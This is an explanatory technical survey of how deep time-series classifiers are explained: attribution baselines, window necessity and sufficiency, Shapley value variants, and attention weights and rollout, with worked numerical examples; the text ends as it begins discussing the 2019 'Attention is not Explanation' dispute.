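# Explaining deep time-series classifiers by scoring time windows

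## Deep time-series classifiers and the scores that explain them

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace, the readings of a motion sensor or the daily prices of a share. Time-series classification assigns a whole sequence to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy" or "arrhythmia". Deep time-series classifiers do this with multi-layer neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. These networks give their users an answer without reasons. Researchers try to supply the reasons, often as scores that mark which parts of the sequence counted towards the answer. This research began to grow quickly around 2019, by the count in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022).

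### Input, class scores and predicted class

The input is a table X with T rows, one per time step, and D columns, one per channel. A channel is a quantity measured at every step, and X[t, d] is the value of channel d at step t. A series is univariate if it has one channel and multivariate if it has several.

For example, Kumar, Taylor and Wong (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI with CLEAR-Trade*, apply a deep classifier to the S&P 500 stock index and colour the influential days for the user. Their network takes in 30 days of trading with five channels: the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, and the trading volume. T = 30 and D = 5, so the table holds 150 numbers. The two classes are "rise" and "fall", according to whether the index on day 31 is above or below its level on day 30. A time window is any unbroken run of rows, such as days 27 to 30, which cover four time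 steps and, over all five channels, 20 numbers.

For each class c the network computes a score f_c(X). A last operation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the scores for "rise" and "fall" are 1.2 and 0.4, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, and the predicted class is "rise". Explanation methods can start from the score or from the probability, and the results differ. If the score for "fall" dropped to −0.6, the probability of "rise" would climb to 0.86 even though the score for "rise" stayed at 1.2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines its explanations on the score.

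### Three kinds of network

A convolutional network slides small sets of learned weights, called filters, along the series. At each position it multiplies the nearby values by the weights and adds up the products. A filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 gives 3 where closing prices run 100, 101, 103, and −3 where they fall by the same amount, so it detects three-day rises. Later layers apply further filters to the outputs of earlier ones. *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression* (Foumani, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design in which three layers use filters of length 8, 5 and 3, so one position in the last layer depends on 14 consecutive time steps. The network then averages each filter's output over the whole series and computes every class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Convolutional networks still perform well. *TimEE* (Küken, Hoo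 and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for univariate series, and InceptionTime, a convolutional network from 2019, shared first place with the paper's own new model.

A recurrent network reads the table one row at a time. At each step it computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from the current measurements and the previous hidden state, using the same weights every time. In the simplest version, the state after day 30 summarises the month, and a final layer converts it into class scores. Day 3 can affect the decision only through the 27 updates that follow it. Over long series, the signal that adjusts the weights in training tends to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. Later designs such as the long short-term memory network add gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state each update keeps.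 Foumani and colleagues found few studies that use recurrent networks for classification, partly because they are slow to train, though many designs combine them with convolutions.

Transformers relate all time steps to one another at once. For each step, an operation called attention computes a weight for every step in the series, with the weights summing to 1, and uses them to average the information at all the steps. With one row per day, 30 days give 30 × 30 = 900 weights, so days 3 and 30 can interact directly. A typical transformer repeats this operation several times in parallel and again in each layer. Attention by itself does not take the order of the steps into account, so designers have to add information about each step's position, as *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) explains. Some recent transformers learn general patterns before they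 are fitted to a particular task; *Mantis* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this using only artificial series.

Reading the numbers inside these networks is not enough to explain a decision. The convolutional design above, with 128, 256 and 128 filters in its three layers, has about 267,000 filter weights for the stock table. Only the 5,120 in the first layer multiply a price or a volume directly, and the rest multiply mixtures of earlier outputs. In *Sequential Interpretability*, Shickel and Rashidi (2020) found that researchers who inspect weights mostly stop at the first layer, and they caution that groups of neurons carry the meaning in higher layers more than single neurons do. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network can pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things (*From Approximation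 to Emergence*, 2026). It is less clear whether superposition is the main obstacle in time-series networks, and *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) argues that transformers do not need it to forecast.

Some researchers study the network's internals. Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, adapted tools from research on language models because, in their view, scores that link input to output leave the internal mechanism largely opaque. This is a fair criticism of window scores, which can at best show where in the series the evidence lay, not how the network processed it.

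### Attribution, baseline and sign

An attribution is a set of scores, one per time step, window or channel, that measures how much each part of the input contributed to one decision. The most detailed attribution has one score for every cell of the table, or 150 scores in the stock case. A user can add up the scores of the cells in a window to get a score for that window.

To measure how much a part of the input contributed to the classifier's score, a method needs a baseline to compare it with. The baseline is a set of values that stands for "no information", commonly zero, the average of the data or a series drawn from the training set. Many methods then divide the difference between the classifier's scores for the actual input and the baseline among the parts of the input.

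A toy model shows why the choice matters. Let u1, u2 and u3 be the percentage change in the index over days 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30, and let the score for "rise" be 0.5 − u2 + 2 × u3. The change over the first ten days does not affect the score. If the index gained 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 per cent in the three windows, the score is 1.2.

| Window | Attribution, baseline "no change" | Attribution, baseline "average gain of 0.5%" |
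|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 0 | 0 |
| Days 11–20 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Days 21–30 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both columns are correct. The middle window is evidence against a rise when compared with a flat market, but it is no evidence when compared with an ordinary market, whose score is 1.0, because the index did what it usually does.

The table shows a signed attribution, in which positive numbers are evidence for the predicted class and negative numbers are evidence against it. Many displays show only the size of each number. A user of such a display would see that the middle window mattered under the first baseline, but could easily mistake it for evidence of a rise.

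For a model this simple, the only choice left is the baseline. In a deep network, the effect of one window depends on the values in the others, so a method must also specify how to treat the other windows while scoring one. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions with the scores. They also distinguish attribution from causal claims about the world. An attribution of +1.2 to the last ten days describes the model's arithmetic and is not evidence that a good fortnight makes the market go up.

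### One decision or the whole model

An attribution is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one decision, such as why the network put a particular month in the class "rise". A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all inputs, for instance that it relies mostly on the last week and hardly at all on volume. *Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification* takes the global approach. It measures which properties of a signal transformers are sensitive to, and finds that these are sharp transitions on the FordA dataset of engine recordings, but frequency and trend on the ECG5000 dataset of heartbeats. A global explanation need not hold for any particular input, because a network that usually relies on the last week may still have classified one month by a crash on day 8.

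Post-hoc methods compute an explanation for a trained network without changing it. The alternative is to build a model whose own workings are the explanation. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024) reports an attempt to do this with a transformer for forecasting, a related task. The researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards parts of the network for matching named concepts, and overall performance did not suffer across six datasets. This approach requires designing and training a model for the purpose, whereas post-hoc methods work on networks already in use. However, a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation, which can misrepresent what the network computed.

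### Why a trace is harder to explain than a photograph

Most attribution methods come from work on images, where a viewer can check the result by eye. Theissler and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a rooster, where anyone can see why the comb would be highlighted. A highlighted stretch of a sensor trace means nothing to most people. Heart traces are a partial exception, because cardiologists know their shapes well, but even there the evidence can be spread over several channels. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of right bundle branch block, a conduction fault that leaves characteristic patterns in two different leads. A heat map can mark both patterns but cannot show that they belong together.

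Neighbouring values in a series are also strongly correlated. The closing price on day 15 is usually close to the prices on days 14 and 16, so blanking out day 15 alone may hardly change the score, even if the network relies heavily on the mid-month price level. Theissler and colleagues point out that two of the most popular methods, LIME and SHAP, assume that input features are independent, which adjacent observations are not.

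Peter and colleagues trained a network to tell female from male speakers by how they pronounced "nine", and it made no errors on the test recordings. They then computed attribution scores for one female and one male recording. Plotted over the sound wave, the scores were scattered across peaks and troughs and were uninformative. When the researchers converted the attributions to frequencies, the highest scores fell in the usual ranges of pitch, 165–255 hertz for the female voice and 90–155 hertz for the male. The network had used a property of the whole recording, which no time window could have shown.

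In other datasets the order of the values hardly matters. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, shuffled the time steps of every series in a dataset in the same random way, which destroys trends and shapes but keeps each measurement in a fixed column. They tested two fast classifiers, neither of them a deep network, on 112 UCR datasets. Accuracy stayed within the run-to-run variation or rose on 38 datasets for one classifier and 36 for the other. This usually happens because each position means the same thing in every sample. In the Strawberry dataset, for example, each position is a fixed wavelength of light, so the "series" is closer to an ordinary table. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 UCR datasets to their origins and counted only 38 as real prediction problems on measurements taken over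 time. A window highlighted by an explanation may therefore mean that a telling pattern occurred there or merely that the values at those positions were high, and the highlighting looks the same in both cases.

### The families of method

Attention-based methods treat a network's attention weights as the importance of each time step. Class activation maps break down the weighted sum behind a convolutional network's class score by time step, while some newer models are designed to compute the decision as a sum of window scores. Gradient methods measure how fast the class score changes when an input value changes slightly, and integrated gradients accumulate those rates along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs. Removal methods replace a window with other values and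 record the change in the score. Shapley methods average the effect of adding a window over all possible orders of adding the windows. Surrogate methods such as LIME fit a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the series. Mask-learning methods search for a small set of values that is enough to preserve the decision. Some non-attribution methods instead give a typical example of the class, or the smallest change that would have altered the prediction.

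Two implementations of the same method can give different scores. Peter and colleagues ran integrated gradients on the same heart-trace network through two software packages, with the same zero baseline and the same 50 steps. Over 443 test records, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of −0.14, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. In the example they show, only one package highlighted the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists look for. That makes its output more plausible to a cardiologist, but not necessarily more faithful to what the network relied on. Four other methods, including simple gradients and removing windows, gave identical results in every package once the settings matched.

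## What it means for a time window to matter

A time window can matter to a decision in several senses, and the same window may matter in one sense but not in another. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates such senses by stating what would make a part of the input irrelevant under each. Five senses cover most of what explanation methods for time series measure.

### Five claims about a window

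The toy stock model from the previous section scores "rise" as 0.5 − u2 + 2 × u3. In the example month, the index gained 0.5 per cent over days 11–20 (u2) and 0.6 per cent over days 21–30 (u3), so the score was 1.2. If the score for "fall" is always 0.4, the model predicts a rise whenever the score for "rise" is above 0.4.

Sensitivity means that a small change to the values in the window changes the score. The slope of the score measures it. For u3 the slope is 2, so an extra gain of 0.01 percentage points in the last ten days adds 0.02 to the score. A slope describes the model only very close to the actual series. Raskutti and colleagues therefore treat a zero slope as the weakest form of irrelevance, weaker than an input having no effect on the score throughout some region around the series, and much weaker than it having no effect anywhere.

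A window is necessary if deleting it changes the decision. Deleting means replacing the window's values with baseline values, here "no change". Without days 21–30, the score drops to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the prediction switches to "fall", so this window is necessary. Without days 11–20, the score rises to 1.7 and the prediction doesn't change.

A window is sufficient if the decision stays the same when everything outside the window is set to baseline values. Days 21–30 pass this test with a score of 1.7. Days 1–10 also pass, even though the score does not depend on them. They pass because a flat month already scores 0.5 and gets the prediction "rise". Passing the test is therefore informative only if the baseline by itself leads to a different decision. Many methods avoid this problem by measuring how much the score changes instead of whether the decision changes.

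A window's contribution is its share of the difference between the actual score and the baseline's score. In the earlier table, days 11–20 contribute −0.5 and days 21–30 contribute +1.2.

A window holds class information if its values help predict the class in the data, whether or not the model uses them. If bad starts to the month usually preceded a rise on day 31, days 1–10 would hold class information that the toy model ignores. Showing that a window holds class information requires labelled data and cannot be done from the trained network alone.

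Class information can mean either what a window reveals about the class by itself or what it adds to the rest of the series. Suppose the index rises on day 31 exactly when the first and last ten days of the month moved in opposite directions, and each window is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the other. Neither window alone helps predict day 31, but the two together determine whether the index rises. Raskutti and colleagues use the same logical pattern to show that the two meanings can give different results even when the inputs are independent.

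One practical check is to train a new model without the window and see whether its errors increase, though the result depends on the kind of model. In another of their examples, one input is the square of another and so adds no information, yet a linear model makes larger errors without it.

### When either of two windows is enough

Suppose a series consists of three windows, A, B and C. The class score is 0.9 when A, B or both are present and 0.5 otherwise, so C has no effect. A heart trace could behave like this if A and B each contained one abnormal beat and a single abnormal beat were enough for the full score. Suppose also that the network assigns the class when the score is above 0.7.

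Deleting any one of A, B, or C leaves the score at 0.9, because A or B is still present. A method that deletes one window at a time therefore gives all three a score of zero and cannot distinguish A and B, which hold the evidence, from C, which never matters. A or B alone gives the full 0.9, while C alone gives 0.5, so A and B are each sufficient but not individually necessary. Deleting both lowers the score to 0.5 and reverses the decision, so only the pair is necessary. Testing every combination would reveal this, but 30 windows have more than a billion combinations.

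These numbers cover only the cases where a beat is present or absent, so they don't determine the sensitivity. If the network responded equally to any beat above a certain height, the sensitivity would be zero for every window, because a slightly smaller beat would still exceed that height.

The contributions of beats A and B must add up to 0.4. Whichever beat is added first gets the whole 0.4, and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the possible orders, as Shapley values do, gives 0.2 to each. But a quite different network, which raises the score only when both beats are present, also gives 0.2 to each.

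| | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score after deleting A | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score with A alone | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fall in score after deleting A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A's contribution, averaged over orders | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A doctor who suspects that one of the beats is a recording error wants to know whether the beat is necessary, meaning that the diagnosis would change without it. The doctor can't tell this from the contribution of 0.2, because the beat has that contribution in both networks, but removing it changes the diagnosis in only one of them.

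### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what the model relied on, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. If window C contained a third abnormal beat that the network did not use, an explanation that highlighted C would be plausible to a cardiologist but unfaithful to the network. If a network had instead learned to recognise a faulty electrode, a faithful explanation would look wrong to the same cardiologist but be far more useful. Plausibility tends to depend on the class information a person can see in the data, so it is weak evidence about the model.

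Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on what its scores are meant to measure. Scores of zero for A, B and C are correct if they measure the effect of deleting each window alone, but wrong if they are meant to show which windows could have produced the decision. Raskutti and colleagues therefore recommend judging a method against the meaning of relevance it targets, and warn against ranking methods that target different meanings.

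Most researchers test faithfulness through the model's output. An explanation passes if altering the inputs with high scores changes the output more than altering the inputs with low scores. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this criterion necessary but insufficient, because an explanation can pass it while misrepresenting how the model works inside. But the criterion isn't necessary when windows are altered one at a time. In the A/B/C network, contributions of 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C are sensible, yet deleting A alone changes the output no more than deleting C.

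### Classes that differ only in frequency

Sometimes no particular window is the reason for a classifier's decision. For example, a dataset might contain series of 100 time steps, where one class is a sine wave with 5 full cycles and the other is a sine wave with 8, each starting at a random point in its cycle. A classifier could tell them apart by the typical gap between zero crossings, which is 10 steps in the slower wave and about 6 in the faster one.

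If the series is divided into five windows of 20 steps, each window is long enough to show the gap, and deleting any one leaves four that still show it. Each window is therefore sufficient and none is necessary, as with A and B above. Dividing the credit equally would give each window a fifth and produce a uniform heat map.

Without noise, every individual time step is irrelevant in both versions, although the series as a whole determines the class. Because the starting point is random, the values at step 40, for example, have the same distribution in both classes, so that step holds no class information by itself. The other 99 steps already determine the frequency, so step 40 adds nothing to them either. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, point out more generally that features such as a dominant frequency are hard to show to a user along the time axis.

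Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, tested explanation methods on such classes. They call properties like frequency latent features, because they underlie the measurements instead of occurring at a particular place among them. They generated artificial univariate series from sums of sine waves and ran ten experiments. In four, the class depended on whether a short distinctive shape was present. The shape filled a fifth of the series and appeared at the start, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, the class depended on the frequency, the phase shift (how far along its cycle a wave starts) or the amplitude, with two experiments each.

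They trained three recurrent and three convolutional networks. They explained the networks' decisions using integrated gradients, the closely related DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and the attention weights of one of the recurrent networks.

The networks generally learned the latent features well. The plain convolutional network classified 96 per cent of series correctly when the class depended on the frequency or the phase shift and almost 100 per cent when it depended on the amplitude, but only 62 per cent when it depended on a local shape. Two of the recurrent networks did hardly better than guessing on phase shifts. The plain long short-term memory network got 52 per cent and a version trained with a different procedure got 54 per cent.

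Schröder and colleagues report that the explanation methods systematically failed to produce relevant results when the class lay in a latent feature, judged both by eye and by numerical measures. They also ran experiments on real recordings of machine bearings, where the latent patterns were known. Three of the networks reached accuracies between 98 and 99.9 per cent on these recordings, so poor classification cannot be the general explanation for the poor heat maps.

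Some of those heat maps may have been faithful. If a network uses the whole series, a map that spreads importance over the whole series is correct, but the user still learns almost nothing from it. At least part of the problem is expressing the answer as time windows. This matters particularly in medicine. *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, notes that many medical signals, including brain recordings, are commonly thought to carry their information in frequencies.

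*What about the Latent Space?* recommends first running several kinds of method and inspecting the maps. If one segment stands out, the classifier is probably responding to a local shape. If the maps make no sense, the paper suggests showing the user a similar series from the other class, which made differences in peak height and phase visible in its examples. People who already know which latent feature is likely to matter can compute it first and score that instead of the raw measurements, much as converting scores to frequencies made sense of the speaker recordings described earlier. However, an unreadable map is fairly weak evidence of a latent feature, because a bad explanation method also produces unreadable maps.

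Another problem with deletion, Rezaei and Liu argue, is that the absence of a feature, which image researchers often represent with black pixels, is not well defined for time series. Setting 20 steps of a sine wave to zero inserts a flat stretch, often with a sudden jump at each end, rather than removing "frequency" from those steps. The resulting series belongs to neither class.

### Inputs that always move together

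Such artificial inputs become a matter of principle when neighbouring values are closely tied to each other. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* examines the problem with three small models. They forecast a next value from two earlier ones, x1 and x2, instead of choosing a class, but the same arithmetic applies to a class score. The models are:

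- f1 = βx2
- f2 = βx2 + γx1
- f3 = βx2 + γ(x2 − δx1)

Here β, γ and δ are nonzero constants. In the data for f1 and f2, x2 equals δx1 plus random noise. In the data for f3, x2 equals δx1 exactly, so the bracket in f3 is always zero and f3 gives the same forecast as f1 on every input that occurs.

If β = 1, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.5, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, then f1 and f3 both give 1. Multiplying out f3 gives 1.5 × x2 − 0.25 × x1, so compared with a baseline of zero, x2 contributes +1.5 and x1 contributes −0.5. Under f1, x2 contributes 1 and x1 contributes 0. Setting x1 to zero would raise f3 from 1 to 1.5, but the pair x1 = 0, x2 = 1 never occurs.

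Under the paper's two conditions for an explanation, models that agree on all inputs that occur must get the same scores, and an input must score zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. By these conditions, x1 should score zero under f1 and f3, and above zero under f2. The scores below are for x1, averaged over many inputs.

| Method | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by the paper | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
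| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Simple gradients, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Every SHAP-type and gradient method gave x1 a non-zero score under f3. KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods distinguished f1 from f2, so the noisy correlation in that data did not mislead them. FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, which replace values with ones that fit the surrounding series, did not falsely credit x1 under f3. But FIT and WinIT also gave x1 a score of zero under f2, where the model plainly uses it. Dynamask was counted as correct under f2 for giving x1 a score of 0.01, but the paper counts the same score as an error when TS-MULE gives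 it to x1 under f1.

The paper also states a theorem that SHAP wrongly credits x1 in a model like f1, but its own KernelSHAP results contradict this. The theorem holds for one version of Shapley values but not for another, and an older dispute centres on the difference between them.

### True to the model or true to the data

To score a part of the input, a Shapley method has to fill in the parts it leaves out. The interventional version draws the missing values without regard to the kept ones, so it produces combinations that may never occur. The conditional version draws only values that occur together with the kept ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, which neighbouring values in a time series rarely are. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the interventional version as true to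 the model and the conditional version as true to the data.

The case for following the model's formula is that an explanation should not credit inputs the model doesn't use. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a model that returns x1, on data where x1 and x2 are always equal, both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. Conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between the two inputs, because knowing x2 reveals x1. The researchers consider this a mistake because they see a program's inputs as the causes of its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. On this view, one should measure the effect of x2 by changing x2 alone.

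They support this with experiments on linear models, including 1,000 runs on smartphone motion data, in which interventional scores came closer to the correct attributions. These experiments add little to the argument, because the researchers defined the correct attribution as each input's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what interventional Shapley values compute for a linear model.

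A loan experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence, because it measures something a user might want. They trained a model to predict defaults on real loans, then simulated applicants who changed up to ten of their characteristics to the average, starting with those scored most important. The predicted risk fell much further when applicants followed the interventional scores than when they followed the conditional ones. Some applicants who followed the conditional scores changed characteristics that the model hardly used.

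But a score that depends on inputs that never occur can be almost arbitrary. In the example above, x1 contributes −γ under f3. Raising γ from 0.5 to 10 changes that contribution from −0.5 to −10 without changing any forecast on real data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that explanations computed on spliced-together inputs are often incorrect and can hide a model's dependence on sensitive characteristics.

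Someone can also exploit this to hide discrimination. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that decide real cases entirely on a sensitive characteristic such as race, but behave differently on unrealistic inputs. Interventional Shapley values then give race no credit, so an auditor who relied on them would clear a discriminatory model.

Following the data also makes sense when the model is only a means of learning about the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores, which pass credit on to the rest of the group, recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did. Training a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes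 gave a similar benefit, and it took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

The conditional version generally takes a lot of computation because it requires estimating how all the inputs depend on one another. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that this version's scores are highly sensitive to sparse data and sometimes counterintuitive. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) says the debate over when to use each version is ongoing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial and computes both.

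For f3, neither version produces the July 2026 paper's expected answer. The interventional score for x1 is −0.5. Conditional scores are the same for f1 and f3, as the paper requires, but if both inputs average zero, they split the credit equally between x1 and x2. Either value can be inferred from the other, so x1 and x2 are in the same position as windows A and B.

The expected answer itself also has a problem. When x2 is exactly δx1, neither input adds anything once the other is known. Raskutti and colleagues demonstrate this symmetry with two identical inputs. The paper's second condition would therefore give zero to both inputs and leave nothing to explain the forecast. We can single out x2 only from the formula of f1, not from its behaviour on real data.

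Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, but consider the interventional version best for most explanations of a model. Their preference seems right for a classifier whose inputs may depart from their usual pattern, for example when a sensor fails or two share prices stop moving together. In such cases, the reaction of f3 to x1 = 0 is a real risk that the user should know about. Their preference is much less convincing for an audit of past decisions, where only the inputs that occurred matter and the model's owner may have something to hide.

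Users of window scores can sometimes avoid the choice. If x1 and x2 fall into the same window, that window contributes 1 under both f1 and f3, in either version. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. Longer windows roughly do this for a time series, but they make the explanation less precise and help only to the extent that correlated values fall within the same window.

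## Attention weights as a measure of importance

Many sequence models compute an attention weight for each time step. When the weights are plotted under a heart trace or a price chart, they look like an attribution that needs no extra calculation. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether these weights show what a model relied on.

### How attention pooling produces a class score

Attention pooling is the simplest design. An encoder, often a recurrent network, first turns the series into one hidden state h_t per time step. The pooling layer then reduces these states to a class score in four steps:

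- A small learned function gives each state a relevance score, e_t = v · tanh(W h_t).
- The softmax converts the relevance scores into weights, α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ exp(e_s), where the sum runs over all time steps s.
- The layer averages the states using these weights, z = Σ α_t h_t.
- A final layer computes the class score, f_c = w_c · z + b_c.

The network learns v, W, w_c and b_c in training, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Putting the formula for z into the formula for the class score gives:

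f_c = b_c + Σ α_t (w_c · h_t)

The class score is therefore a sum with one term per time step. Each term is the attention weight times w_c · h_t, which is the state's support for class c and can be negative.

### The argument for reading weights as importance

Vinayavekhin, Chaudhury and colleagues (2018), in *Focusing on What is Relevant*, designed an attention layer for motion recordings and video. They treat large weights as marking the frames that led to a classification. This reading has three premises:

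- The output is a weighted average of the hidden states.
- A larger weight means more influence on the output.
- Hidden state t stands for time step t.

The pooling layer computes a weighted average, with weights that the network derives from the same series. Changing one time step therefore changes its relevance score and, because the weights must add up to 1, all the other weights too. This means a time step can affect the class score by reducing the weights of others. Some networks also pass the average through further non-linear layers, so the class score is not a simple sum over time steps.

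A larger weight does not guarantee more influence, because the class score depends on the weight times the support. Suppose a series has two windows, A and B, with one hidden state each and relevance scores of 2.2 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If A's state has a support of 0 for the class and B's has a support of 5, A contributes 0 to the class score and B contributes 0.5.

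| | Window A | Window B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Support for the class | 0 | 5 |
| Contribution (weight × support) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class score if the window's weight is set to zero and the other's to 1 | 5 | 0 |

Window B supplies the entire score of 0.5, although A has nine times its weight. This can happen because the network uses separate learned numbers for relevance and support. Training tends to reduce this mismatch by shifting weight towards states with above-average support for the correct class. But the network uses the same weights for every class, so window A might add nothing to the score for "rise" and still affect the decision by lowering the score for "fall".

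The last row of the table shows that A also matters because its large weight dilutes the evidence in B. Without A, the score would rise from 0.5 to 5. The weight of 0.9 accurately describes A's role in the calculation, but a user would be wrong to take A as evidence for the class. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

The weights also matter less when the states are alike. If both windows had a support of 3, the score would be 3 whatever the weights were.

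### Layers that mix time steps

A hidden state usually contains information from many time steps. For example, a recurrent network's state might be a single number that keeps 90 per cent of its previous value each day and adds that day's measurement. If the measurement is 1 every day, the state after day 30 is about 9.6, of which day 30 contributed only 1. An attention weight of 1 on this state would highlight the last day, even though almost 90 per cent of the state came from the other 29 days. Bidirectional recurrent networks read the series both forwards and backwards, so every state can contain information from the whole series.

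Each layer of a transformer further mixes the states of different positions. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested how this affects the link between attention weights and word importance in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

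They proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. It first allows for residual connections, which add each position's old state to its new one. If W is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over the attention operations that run in parallel, rollout replaces it with:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Here I is the table that connects each position only to itself. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all the layers together.

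Suppose a two-layer transformer classifies a series using the final state of window B. In the second layer, B's attention weights are 0 on A and 1 on B, so a map of the last layer gives A a score of 0. In the first layer, B's weights are 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, which the correction changes to 0.4 and 0.6. The second layer passes these on unchanged, so rollout gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B.

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow through them, reached 0.70. The correlations were much lower, at most 0.14, when Abnar and Zuidema compared the weights with gradients in DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. They advise caution because rollout and flow both simplify what the network does.

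Rollout helps with the mixing of positions but does not measure how much each state supports the class. In the pooling example, it would still give A a score of 0.9. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout produces the same map whichever class scores highest. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets a rollout map as describing how attention passes information along, not how the hidden states develop.

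Gradient-weighted attention accounts for the class by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. This gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the weight grew. In the pooling example, the gradients are the supports, 0 and 5, so the products are 0 and 0.5, which are the correct contributions. In a deep transformer, the gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes to the weights, and the method must combine products from many layers, so the results may not add up to the class score.

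### RETAIN's contribution formula

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, had already changed the network itself to make its weights easier to interpret. RETAIN predicts heart failure from a patient's past visits. Each visit j is a list x_j of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. The network works as follows:

- It converts each visit separately into a shorter list of numbers, v_j = E x_j.
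- Two recurrent networks read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces an attention weight α_j for each visit, and the other a list β_j of weights between −1 and 1 for the entries of v_j.
- It adds up the weighted visits, c = Σ α_j (β_j ⊙ v_j), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries.
- The class score is w · c + b.

With α and β held fixed, every step from the codes to the class score is linear. The score, apart from the constant b, therefore splits exactly into one contribution for each code k at each visit j:

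contribution = α_j × [w · (β_j ⊙ E_k)] × x_{j,k}

Here E_k is the column of E for code k. For a code that is present (x = 1) in a visit with a weight of 0.1, the contribution is 0.5 if the term in square brackets is 5, and −0.5 if it is −5. The formula thus gives a signed attribution that includes the support missing from a plain attention map. It also assigns each contribution to the right visit, because v_j contains nothing from other visits.

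RETAIN was about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network on the records of about 264,000 patients. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) applied the same formula to glucose forecasts for people with diabetes and found no benefit from reading the history backwards.

However, RETAIN computes both α and β from the whole history, while the formula holds them fixed. Deleting a visit with a contribution of 0.5 would also change the weights of the remaining visits, so the score could fall by more or less than 0.5, or even rise. The contributions add up correctly, but they do not show which visits were necessary.

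### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention pooling on text. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

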